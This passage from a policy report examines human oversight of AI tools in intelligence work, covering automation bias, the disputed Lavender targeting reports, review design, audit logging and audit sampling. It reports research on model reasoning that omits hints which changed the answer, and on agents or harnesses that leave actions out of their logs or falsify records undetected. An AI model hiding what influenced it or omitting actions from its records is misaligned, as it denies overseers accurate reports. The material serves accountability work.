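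The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested people on decisions closer to their own jobs. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. Gaudeul and colleagues told a conference that both groups followed the advice in 55% of cases. The fair AI led to less gender bias in the decisions, though the participants' own biases still influenced their choices. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

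The participants would have struggled to do better, because discrimination is usually visible only across many cases. A banker who sees one rejected applicant can't tell whether the AI would have accepted a similar applicant of the other sex. The analyst confirming names has the same difficulty if the tool flags one ethnic group too often. An agency has to look for that kind of error in the totals and can't expect reviewers to notice it.

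There is less evidence on intelligence analysts. Blanchard and Taddeo left automation bias to future research in their 2023 review, and Kahn and colleagues describe their study of cadets as the first direct experimental evidence from a military population. In all these experiments, participants judged a single recommendation. An analyst checking a page of text from a language model instead has many claims to verify and no obvious place to start.

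### The reports about Lavender

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping concerns targeting in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that in the first weeks of the war the military relied almost completely on the system, which marked as many as 37,000 people, and did not require officers to examine the intelligence behind each name. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about "20 seconds" on a target, just to make sure it was a man. According to the article, the military knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

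On those figures, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Spending twenty seconds on each of the 37,000 names would take about 200 hours, while ten minutes each would take more than 6,000. Extra time would have helped only if officers had used it to check something other than the target's sex. That check might show that a militant's phone now belonged to a woman, but it would miss every man whom the system had wrongly marked.

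The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account, telling *The Guardian* that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. In a longer statement (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026), it said that an entry in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target. It also said that a second, authorised intelligence officer must approve each identification and that a commander decides whether to strike.

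The IDF and the officers agree that the military used a tool called Lavender in its work on suspected militants and that people formally made the decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The two sides disagree about whether Lavender predicts who is a militant. Their accounts of human review could both be accurate, because the military mostly described its rules and the officers described what they did. Analysts may not have checked each name even if the rules required it.

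The well-known 20-second figure is uncertain. It comes from one officer's account of one person's work, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the sources' claims. In a footnote based on later reporting by *The Washington Post*, Kahn and colleagues say that the early accounts of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect" and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, outsiders should look more closely at who set the threshold and why.

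Later accounts have not settled the matter. *'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) describes the directors' documentary of the same name, for which they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The film is not independent confirmation, because Abraham also wrote the 2024 report and the directors had already published some of the testimony in earlier articles. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak describe Lavender as scoring everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, but their account of its data draws on the press reports, so it is not independent confirmation either.

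On 11 September 2026 the IDF replied that nobody could verify the film's witnesses, or even that they had served in the military. Two weeks later, i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) reported a military official's claim that all of them had worked in the first of seven stages of targeting and had no access to the others. These replies are hard to reconcile. The second also leaves open whether the witnesses were right about the first stage, which may well be where someone is supposed to check the tool's output. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) described a detailed rebuttal in which the military again denied letting AI select targets. If the military kept records of which files officers opened before approving each name, an independent examination of those records could resolve much of the dispute.

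### The case against relying on reviewers

The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), notes that governments increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard when software helps make decisions about people. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that require such oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. He argues that the requirement can do harm, because an agency can defend a doubtful tool by saying that a person has the final say. Green would require agencies to present evidence, before adopting a tool, that both the tool and the planned oversight work, and to obtain public approval.

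Walter (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in a policy brief, citing an online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's wrong recommendations. Walter would use human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

One reply is that some reviewers clearly do overrule software. Europe's Passenger Information Units rejected most of their software's matches, though checking a passport number is much easier than judging whether someone's payments look suspicious. The cadets' results also suggest that the choice of reviewer matters. Green could accept all this and answer that an agency should then easily be able to produce the evidence he asks for.

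His remedy is harder to apply to secret tools. An intelligence agency cannot put most of them to a public vote, so the evidence would have to go to an overseer with security clearance, who may be less demanding than the public. Rejecting a tool because nobody can check it well enough also has drawbacks, such as messages going untranslated.

Green's argument is strongest against an agency that accepts a poor tool because a person will check its output. In its impact assessment for the missile-buyer tool, the agency might claim that the 1% false positive rate is tolerable because an analyst reviews every flag. Whoever approves the assessment should disregard that claim until the agency has measured how many wrong flags its analysts catch.

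### Designing the review

Warning reviewers about automation bias is the easiest remedy, but the agency also has to change the work itself. The EU's AI Act, which exempts national security, explicitly mentions the bias in its rules on human oversight (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). But an analyst who knows about the bias still has only two and a half minutes to review each flag.

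An agency can have analysts record their own judgement before they see the tool's output. For the missile-buyer tool, the analyst would read the payment records, write "probably a buyer" or "probably not", and only then see the score. If the analyst's answer changes, a supervisor can see that the score changed it. This will not remove the tool's influence, since the participants in both aircraft experiments answered first and many still switched. Those experiments did not include a group that saw the advice first, so they do not measure how much answering first helps.

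Asking analysts for a judgement before they see the tool's result works poorly if they receive only flagged cases, because they already know the tool flagged each one. The agency can mix unflagged people into the queue, but that means examining more people's records without any grounds for suspicion. Analysts also cannot give a prior judgement on a message in a language they do not read.

Reviewers need the original material, such as the payment records, the recording or the full photograph, because an explanation from the tool is a poor substitute. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs get people to verify the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The software can block the "confirm" button until the analyst has opened the source, but this doesn't prove that the analyst examined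 it.

A second reviewer helps if the two work independently. If each catches 90% of wrong flags and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 99%. If the second catches only half of what the first missed, together they catch 95%, and five times as many errors get through. The second reviewer will often miss the same errors if both rely on the same bad translation, or if the screen shows that a colleague has already approved the name. The agency should hide the first decision and, where it can, give the second reviewer a different way to check the evidence.

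Workload limits make the other measures possible. At ten minutes per case and six hours of reviewing a day, an analyst can handle 36 cases. When more arrive, the agency can add staff, raise the threshold for review or let cases wait. Without a limit, supervisors will be tempted to shorten each review, which no one outside the team will notice.

Many systems require written reasons only when analysts reject the tool's result, which makes accepting it the quickest way to finish. Analysts should have to give a reason whether they accept or reject the result. The reason should cite a fact from the source, such as a payment to a particular supplier on a particular date, rather than just say "consistent with the score". Compliance staff can look for the same sentence pasted into hundreds of cases, though copied reasons are harder to spot if analysts have a language model write them.

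Finally, reviewers who override the tool need protection. Directive 505 gives US intelligence staff the right to reject AI findings, but that right is of little use to someone who expects a bad appraisal for using it. An agency can promise not to punish reviewers for a documented, reasonable override that turns out badly, and can investigate wrongly accepted findings as seriously as wrongly rejected ones. It can also ensure that the manager who sponsored the tool does not appraise the reviewers.

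### When the tool writes a summary

Giving the reviewer the sources works less well when a tool has summarised them. Suppose an analyst receives a one-page summary of forty intercepted conversations. If every sentence links to the passage behind it, the analyst can catch an invented claim or a distorted quotation in a few minutes. But if the summary leaves out the conversation in which the suspect turned down the deal, checking the links won't reveal the omission, because every sentence in the summary can still be true.

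To find the omission, someone has to read what the summary leaves out. Reading all forty conversations at ten minutes each would take almost seven hours and make the summary pointless. Reading four at random gives only a 10% chance of finding the one that matters. The analyst can improve those odds by starting with conversations the summary doesn't cite. It also helps to list, before reading the summary, the facts that would count against the suspicion, and then search the originals for them. A second AI tool could also search for them, but it may misunderstand the same slang.

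For most summaries, an agency will have to accept some omissions and measure how common they are. Staff could pick 60 summaries at random each quarter and read all the source material for each. If they found no serious omissions, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one summary in twenty had one. This check can't show whether the summary on a particular suspect is complete, so a person should read the source material before an agency puts someone on a watch list or asks an ally to arrest them.

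### Measuring a reviewer

An agency can measure its reviewers' accuracy by adding seeded test cases, which have a known right answer, to their queue unannounced. Airport security similarly projects fictional weapons onto the X-ray images of real bags. For the missile-buyer tool, a test case might be a flagged man whose payment records show that the tool confused him with someone else.

Suppose an analyst catches 27 of 30 seeded errors. The catch rate is 90%, but luck has a large effect with so few cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. A colleague who catches 24 of 30 has an interval of about 61% to 92%. These intervals overlap too much for a manager to conclude that the first analyst is better. If ten analysts review 30 cases each and catch 270 of the 300, the team's interval is about 86% to 93%, or somewhat wider if some analysts are much better than others. Seeded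 cases are therefore more useful for judging the review process than for ranking staff.

A 90% catch rate may also be too low. At the looser setting described earlier, the missile-buyer tool flagged 90 buyers and 9,999 other people. Analysts who catch 90% of the wrong flags would still confirm about 1,000 of them. Even if they also confirmed all 90 buyers, only 8% of the people on the final list would be buyers. To raise that share to half, they would have to catch more than 99% of the wrong flags, and a test with 30 cases is too small to establish that they do.

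The results depend heavily on how the agency chooses the cases:

- They should be as hard to spot as real errors. The best source is past mistakes that the agency discovered some other way.
- Some should be correct flags. A reviewer who rejects everything catches 30 errors out of 30.
- They should be rare, because people who keep finding errors will look harder than usual. At one case in 50, an analyst needs 1,500 reviews, or about 250 hours at ten minutes each, to encounter 30.
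- Someone outside the team should keep the list and remove each case after the decision, before a fictional suspect ends up in a real report.

The agency can test summaries in the same way. Staff copy one conversation, add a sentence that clears the suspect, and run the summary tool on the copy. They then check whether the summary leaves the sentence out and, if so, whether the reviewer notices.

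### What an override rate means

Overseers will usually find it easier to get the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject. A low rate alone doesn't show that the tool is accurate, as the agency may say, or that the reviewers are inattentive, as critics may say. In each row of this table, reviewers reject 10 of 1,000 outputs, an override rate of 1%.

| | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Errors that get through |
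|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful reviewers | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Poor tool, careless reviewers | 200 | 10 | 0 | 190 |
| Good tool, confused reviewers | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A high override rate isn't proof of good review either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment went against the AI in 45% of cases, but this did not prevent discrimination.

An overseer can estimate how many errors got through by combining the rate with the results of seeded tests. Suppose analysts reject 50 of 1,000 outputs, and a careful recheck finds that 45 of the 50 were wrong. If the analysts catch 90% of errors, there were about 50 errors (45 ÷ 0.9), and 5 got through. Given the interval from the 30 test cases, that number could be anywhere from 1 to 17. These estimates assume that the test cases were as hard to catch as the real errors, and if they were easier, more errors got through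 than estimated.

An overseer without seeded tests can still compare the override rate with the error rate in the impact assessment. If testing before launch found serious mistakes in 5% of translations and reviewers now reject 0.2%, either the model has improved a great deal or the reviewers are missing most of its mistakes. Someone should recheck a sample to find out which. The agency should not set a target for overrides, because staff could meet it by rejecting translations at random.

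## Recording what analysts and models do

An agency can calculate an override rate, or check whether an analyst opened the payment records, only if its software recorded what people did as they worked. Directive 505 does not specify what a log must contain. Outside standards are not much help yet, because the ones covering AI logs were still drafts in September 2026, according to Zhao (2026) in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*.

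### Recording a search

Suppose the analyst tracing buyers for the missile programme searches intercepted messages for a supplier's telephone number. A useful entry in the audit log would look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Entry and time | No. 48,211, 14 September 2026, 10:42:07 |
| User | Analyst 4417, signed in with a personal smart card |
| Search term | 555-0142 |
| Data set | Intercepted messages, March to August 2026 |
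| Legal basis | Weapons authorisation 26-031; owner of the number is foreign, checked 11 September |
| Reason | Number appears on the 3 August invoice for two gyroscopes, document 9120 |
| Approver | Lawyer 0093, approval 7715 at 10:31 |
| Results | 212 messages from 38 people; analyst opened 9 and exported 2 to draft report 5520 |

This reason is useful because someone else can look up the invoice. "Foreign intelligence" would be a less useful reason because it would fit every search the agency makes. A menu of standard reasons has the same weakness, but it makes entries easier to count, so an agency might use a menu and also require a written sentence.

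The lawyer has to give the approval from their own account, rather than have the analyst type the lawyer's name in a box. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) mentions a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to keep eavesdropping on a love interest. Zhao draws a similar distinction for AI agents. A click on "confirm" in the agent's own chat window shows only that someone using that account clicked. A permission is better evidence if a separate server issues it in advance and records exactly what it covers.

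AI search complicates the log's "search term" field. If the analyst asks for "people who may be selling gyroscopes", the software may turn this into other terms or look for messages with a similar meaning. The log then needs to record the analyst's words, the searches the software ran and the version of the model that ranked the results. Without these, nobody can work out later why the search returned a particular person's messages.

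The software should write the log entry before it displays any results, and block the search if it cannot write one. It should also log searches that return nothing, because an analyst who looks up a former partner has misused the system even if no messages are found.

### Recording what a model did

A few minutes later, the analyst asks a model to summarise forty conversations. The entry for this needs more fields:

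| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Entry and time | No. 48,236, 14 September 2026, 10:58:30, linked to searches 48,211 and 48,219 |
| User | Analyst 4417 |
| Model | Summary model 3.2, fingerprint of the model file, settings, random seed 7781 |
| Prompt | Standing instructions, version 14; "Summarise this supplier's dealings with the front company" |
| Documents retrieved | 40 conversations, each listed by number and fingerprint |
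| Tools called | Translation model 5.1 on 23 conversations; company register, search for "Norvale Trading" |
| Output | Full summary and the model's written reasoning; 3 passages marked as doubtful translations |
| What the analyst did | Opened 2 of the 40 conversations, deleted one sentence, copied the rest into draft report 5520 at 11:09 |

The last row records whether the analyst opened the conversations or only the summary, a detail many systems would leave out. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs usually cover inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions, but that many serious failures come from how people delegate to the system and oversee it.

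An AI agent may take dozens of steps after one request, so the log should record the original request's number with each step, along with the details of the action. Zhao examined a draft standard on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The draft requires at least seven fields in an audit record, including the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that an agent searched the payments database without showing whose payments it was looking for.

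### Running the prompt again

An inspector who doubts the summary might send the logged prompt to the same model again, but the second summary may well differ. Models usually choose each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, where a model always takes the word with the highest score, the same prompt can produce different text depending on whether the server processes it alone or with other requests, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026).

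Part of the cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. If a computer keeps four digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1000 + 0.8, which rounds to 1001. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how they group their additions. When two candidate words have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and so change the text that follows.

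*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect across several types of chip. It was negligible for words the model gave a probability near 0 or 1, and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Many words in that middle range are harmless choices between synonyms, but some determine whether the output says a suspect accepted or refused a deal. The differences can also accumulate. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests in which a model's accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

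Recording the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, removes one source of variation. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposed system for auditing groups of AI agents, records both the seed and a fingerprint of the model. But the seed does not control which requests are processed together in a batch, and this can also change the output. By the time an inspector arrives, the supplier may also have withdrawn the model, or the agency may have deleted some of the documents. The log therefore has to contain the original output.

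Repeated runs can still show roughly how often the model produces a doubtful sentence. If the sentence appears in 15 of 20 runs, the model clearly tends to write it. If it appears in none, the inspector cannot conclude that the analyst made it up, because a sentence that the model writes in 14% of runs has about a 5% chance of being absent from all 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

### Why a model's reasoning is weak evidence

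Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out things that influenced the answer, making it an incomplete record of how the model reached it. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a misleading hint to a question and checking whether a model that switches to the hinted answer mentions the hint in its reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) shows a case in which the hint changed the answer while the reasoning stayed nearly the same.

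Models often fail to mention information that influenced their answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models trained to reason mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had led one of 12 models to a wrong answer. In 55.4% of these cases, the model's internal reasoning diverged from the answer shown to users, and the rate ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. An agency should therefore log both the internal reasoning and the displayed answer where it can. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that the internal reasoning may be the more faithful of the two.

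An inspector can still use the model's reasoning as a lead and then test it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which the reasoning tended to be faithful when the model could not perform well without it. The experiments with hints used test questions, which differ a good deal from intercepted conversations, so their results may not apply there.

If the analyst's prompt included the remark "we're fairly sure he is the buyer", the inspector can run the prompt 20 times with the remark and 20 times without it. If the summary calls the man a buyer in 18 runs with the remark and 4 without it, the remark influenced the model, even if the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. This test requires the log to contain the whole prompt.

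### Making changes detectable

An ordinary log is a file or database that someone with enough access can edit. A tamper-evident log makes later changes or deletions mathematically detectable. An agency can build one in four steps.

1. **Hash each entry.** A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32 bytes. Changing "2 of the 40 conversations" to "20 of the 40" gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find another entry with the same one.
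2. **Chain the entries.** Each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash. If someone alters entry 48,236, its hash no longer matches the one built into entry 48,237.
3. **Build a Merkle tree.** The software combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs up the results and repeats this until one hash remains at the top.
4. **Lodge the top hash with an outside body.** The overseer keeps it somewhere the agency cannot change it.

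The fourth step is essential because someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate every later hash, producing a new chain that looks intact. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026), which controls what AI agents may do, uses a hash chain with numbered entries, and the paper acknowledges that only an external copy of the latest hash would expose such a rewrite.

The tree lets the overseer check one entry with few hashes. To prove that C is in a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the agency gives the overseer C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The overseer hashes C, combines the result with D's hash, combines that with the hash for A and B, and compares the answer with the lodged top hash. The proof needs two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For a log of 1,048,576 entries (2^20), it needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes.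 With only a chain, the overseer might need a hash for every later entry, up to about 34 megabytes.

This technology is well established. *Right to History* (2026) describes Certificate Transparency's use of Merkle trees to protect billions of the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. It also cites an earlier design whose proofs took only 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

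Each time the agency lodges a new top hash, the overseer should ask for a second kind of proof, showing that the agency has only added to the old log and changed nothing in it. If several bodies receive hashes, they should compare them in case the agency keeps a different log for each. Anyone can still rewrite entries made since the last hash, so lodging hashes hourly instead of monthly leaves at most an hour's entries exposed rather than a month's. A fixed schedule avoids revealing when the agency was busy.

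### Proving that a search followed the rules

An agency may want to convince the public or a foreign government that it follows its rules without showing them the log. Frankle and colleagues designed a system to do this for secret court orders that require US technology companies to hand over users' data. These orders often stay sealed long after the reason for secrecy has passed, partly because judges forget about them.

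The system relies on cryptographic commitments. A judge publishes a string of characters calculated from the order and a random number. Nobody can read the order from the string, and the judge cannot later substitute a different order. Without the random number, someone could guess a likely name, calculate its string and check whether it matches the published one.

The procedure has three stages:

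1. The judge posts a commitment to the order on a public ledger that nobody can edit, with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The law enforcement agency posts a commitment to its request to the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order. Such a proof convinces the reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it.
3. The company posts a commitment to its reply and a proof that it supplied only the data covered by the order.

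When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the first commitment and check that the order is the original.

Courts can also publish totals without revealing what any one court did. Suppose three agencies want to publish the total number of searches they ran without approval, and their counts are 4, 7 and 2. One body gives them the random numbers 310, 85 and 520. Each agency adds its own count and sends the result (314, 92 or 522) to a second body, which reports only the sum, 928. The first body subtracts the sum of its random numbers, 915, and gets the total, 13. Neither body learns any agency's count unless the two bodies share what they know.

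Frankle and colleagues tested several versions of this idea, simulating the judges on one computer with made-up data. In the fastest version, once twelve servers representing the appeal courts had received the judges' data, they calculated a total for 1,000 judges in under 20 seconds. Counting how many judges had exceeded a certain number took much longer, but that is acceptable for a report published once or twice a year.

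Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* had already proposed applying zero-knowledge proofs to secret surveillance law. *Seldom* (2024) is a design for an anonymity network that can unmask a user under controlled conditions. It records each unmasking request and the reason for it, but not the user's identity. The public sees the record after a delay, while authorised outsiders can see selected parts at once. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents of an AI agent's log by default, so that its owner can disclose individual events. The UN (2023) describes zero-knowledge proofs as a way to audit private information, for example to check that a company paid the right tax without seeing its accounts.

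An intelligence agency could use such a proof to show that a lawyer had approved every logged search marked as aimed at a journalist. That rule is easy to express mathematically because it compares two records and their times, but a rule that searches must be "proportionate" is not easy to express this way. The proof also would not reveal a journalist whom the analyst had marked as a shopkeeper. An inspector with a security clearance can read the entries directly and will usually learn more from them, so these proofs are mainly useful for people who are not allowed to see the log.

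### What European law requires

The EU has two sets of logging rules. The older set, in *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor* of the 2016 directive on police data, mostly covers what people do with records, while *Article 12* of the EU AI Act mostly covers what the system does.

| | Police data directive, Article 25 | AI Act, Article 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Automated systems that process personal data for law enforcement | High-risk AI systems |
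| Events | Collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system |
| Who and why | Justification and time for each consultation or disclosure; the user's identity where possible | No reason required; people who verify results only for certain biometric systems |
| Access by regulators | On request | Not covered in this article |

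For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the AI Act sets a more exact minimum. The log must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. A police force that uses face recognition would need to combine these requirements with the directive's rules to get a log even roughly similar to the two invented entries. Neither article requires a tamper-evident log.

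The AI Act's logging duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the act lists as high-risk, including many in policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Public authorities' existing systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

*Directive (EU) 2016/680* (vLex, 2016) does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, so, like the AI Act, it does not bind an agency that acts purely for national security. Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, points out that national security is difficult to separate from public security, to which EU law does apply. An agency that shares a tool with the police would be wise to build the log to the police standard from the start, because it cannot create missing entries later.

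### Storing the log and limiting access

Storage is a fairly small obstacle to logging. Suppose 5,000 analysts each make 100 requests a day to a language model, and each request takes 200 kilobytes to log, including copies of the retrieved documents. The logs would grow by 100 gigabytes a day, or 25 terabytes in a working year, which would fit on one or two large hard drives. Storing references to the documents instead of copies, at 20 kilobytes per request, would reduce the yearly total to about 2.5 terabytes.

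Copies create a legal problem, however. If the agency has to delete an innocent person's messages after a set period, a copy in the log would keep them past the deadline. If the agency logs only references, an inspector may later find that the document behind a disputed summary no longer exists. The agency has to choose how long to keep the contents, and should suspend deletion when someone opens an investigation.

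The AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Six months is short for intelligence work, where a wrong entry on a watch list may do harm for years before anybody questions it.

A sensible compromise is to delete each entry's contents but keep its outline for longer. The method in *aiAuthZ* removes the encrypted contents of old entries, keeps the hashes and decisions so that the chain still works, and adds an entry to record the deletion. The hashes need the same random numbers as the judge's commitments, and the agency has to delete those numbers too. Otherwise someone could test whether a deleted entry contained a particular telephone number by hashing that number. After deletion, the log can still show that a search took place and who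 approved it, but not whether the analyst had a good reason for it.

A complete log of an intelligence agency's searches is one of the most sensitive files it owns. The search terms show whom the agency is interested in, and the recorded reasons show what it already knows about them, so a foreign spy could learn both without seeing any intercepted messages. ODNI's Directive 505 generally requires output from an AI tool that could reveal classified data to carry the highest classification of anything the tool has been exposed to. A log that stores such output may therefore be off limits to some of the compliance staff who are supposed to check it. Keeping the output in a separate encrypted part of the log would let more people read the rest.

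No single person should be able to search the data and also change the record of the search. The administrators who keep the log running should not hold the keys to its contents, and compliance staff should be able to read entries but not edit them. The software should record each time someone views the log in a second log that a different team controls. Police forces in the EU may use their logs only to check that processing was lawful, monitor themselves, protect the data and support criminal proceedings. Intelligence agencies need a similar limit because, without one, staff will eventually search the log for intelligence.

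### Actions that never reach the log

A tamper-evident log can show that nobody altered the recorded entries after the agency lodged their hashes, but not that the software recorded everything. Zhao proves this by comparing two versions of the same month, identical except that in one the agent also took a forbidden action and left it out of its log. The two logs are the same, so nobody can tell the months apart from the log alone, however many hashes and signatures it has.

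Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, showed that this happens in practice. They studied the software that runs an AI agent, which passes messages to the model and calls tools for it. In all 16 products they examined, only that software wrote the agent's record. They added a hash chain to one product and made the product falsify its record as it ran. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14, and the chain passed its check in all 28.

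Another product lost information without any interference. When the model's reply called for several actions at once, the software rejected it, prompted the model for a single action, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, replies were missing from 19 of 28 records in one set of runs, and nothing in those records showed that they were incomplete.

Careful reading is not a reliable way to detect altered records. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, a panel of human readers identified 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. It worked far better to compare each record with an independent ledger of the traffic between the software and the model, looking for items that appeared in only one of the two. On one set of runs, this found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered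 records. An agency would probably get somewhat worse results, because these were programming tasks in a closed test environment where the ledger captured all the traffic.

In the missile-buyer case, the second record could come from the database that holds the intercepted messages, provided a different team runs it. A search that appears in the database's record but not in the analyst's log went unlogged. One that appears only in the log may have failed, or somebody may have invented the entry. If the agency loses an hour of approval records during a server move, Zhao would have the auditor call the searches from that hour undecidable and report the loss as a separate failing. It would be wrong to treat all those searches as violations or to assume that the lawyer had approved them.

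Even two records cannot cover what happens outside the system. An analyst can read a name from the screen and type it into a free chatbot on a home computer, or ask a friend at an allied service to run the search. Activity also goes unrecorded when nobody has connected a feature to the log, as the FBI found with some of its searches. Agencies can block some of these routes by controlling exports and devices, but Frankle and colleagues accept that no technology alone can ensure that a log matches real events.

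The written reason has a similar weakness. An officer who wants to check on a neighbour can enter the number of a real case, and the log will record that false reason. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of police staff who look up a neighbour, relative or friend on the Police National Computer, and expects the log to show what information was available to them. That helps an investigator who already suspects misuse. Without that suspicion, someone has to open the case file and check whether the neighbour is connected to the case.

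## Checking the records for violations

A false reason can go unnoticed in a log for years until someone compares it with the case file. Auditors can check every entry, a random sample, or the entries most likely to be improper.

Suppose an agency's analysts run a million searches a year. To check one properly, an auditor opens the case file and looks for the name or telephone number the analyst searched for, which takes about five minutes. Checking them all would take 83,000 hours, or about 50 auditors working full-time. At ten seconds per entry, two auditors could get through the whole log, but they would notice little beyond blank fields and obvious jokes.

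Reading every entry in order also hides patterns. If an analyst searches for the same person 150 times in a year, the auditor sees 150 ordinary-looking entries scattered among a million others. Full review therefore suits small, sensitive categories. If 400 searches a year target journalists, one auditor can check them all in 33 hours.

### What a random sample can establish

Let p be the share of entries that break the rules, and n the number of entries an auditor draws at random. The chance that any one drawn entry follows the rules is 1 − p, so the chance that all n do is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

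| Violation rate | Violations in a million searches | Entries needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

The size of the log barely affects how many entries an auditor needs to sample. Detecting a violation rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 entries, whether the log holds a million or a hundred million.

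When an agency announces that its auditors checked a random sample of 500 out of a million searches and found no violations, the auditors still can't rule out 6,000 improper searches at the usual 95% confidence. If 0.6% of all searches were improper, a sample of 500 would contain none of them about 5% of the time (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05). Dividing 3 by the sample size gives roughly the same upper limit on the violation rate.

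These figures hold if the auditors draw the sample themselves from a complete log and recognise every violation in the sample. If they recognise only half of the violations, they need 5,990 entries instead of 2,995.

Random sampling works well for finding common, careless errors, such as searches under an expired authorisation, and is the only one of the three methods that can estimate with little work how common such errors are. It is nearly useless for finding rare abuse. If an analyst looks up a former partner once, a random sample of 2,995 entries has a 0.3% chance of including that search.

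### Picking out suspicious searches

Abuse often leaves traces that auditors can look for. They can list names that one analyst has searched for repeatedly without a matching case, searches made outside working hours, searches for staff members' relatives, and activity on the accounts of people who have left the agency. Software can check every log entry for these signs, or learn each analyst's normal habits and flag activity that differs from them.

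Automated detection has the same difficulty with rare targets as the tools it is supposed to monitor. Suppose 100 of the million searches are abusive, and the software flags 80 of them along with 0.5% of the proper ones. That makes about 5,000 false positives, so only 1.6% of the flagged searches are abusive. Investigating every flag for half an hour would take about 2,500 hours. Automated detection is still far better than random sampling, since auditors who spent the same time on 30,000 random entries could expect to find three abusive searches.

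| Method | Auditors' time | Abusive searches found, out of 100 | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 83,000 hours | Up to 100 | Patterns across entries; convincing false reasons |
| Random sample of 2,995 | 250 hours | 0.3 on average | Nearly all rare abuse |
| Automated flags | 2,500 hours | 80 | Abuse that fits no rule |

Nobody knows how many abusive searches actually occur, so nobody can tell from the flags alone how many the software missed. Compliance staff can estimate its catch rate by running fake improper searches, called seeded test cases, from ordinary accounts and counting how many it flags.

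### Twelve cases at the NSA

In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) described the 12 proven cases of deliberate misuse of the agency's interception powers since the start of 2003. Most involved a current or former partner.

| How the misuse came to light | Cases | Time since the misuse began |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of searches | 4 | Four days in one case; the same year in the others |
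| Polygraph test, or the approach of one | 3 | Seven years; two years; not stated |
| Employee's own report | 2 | The same year |
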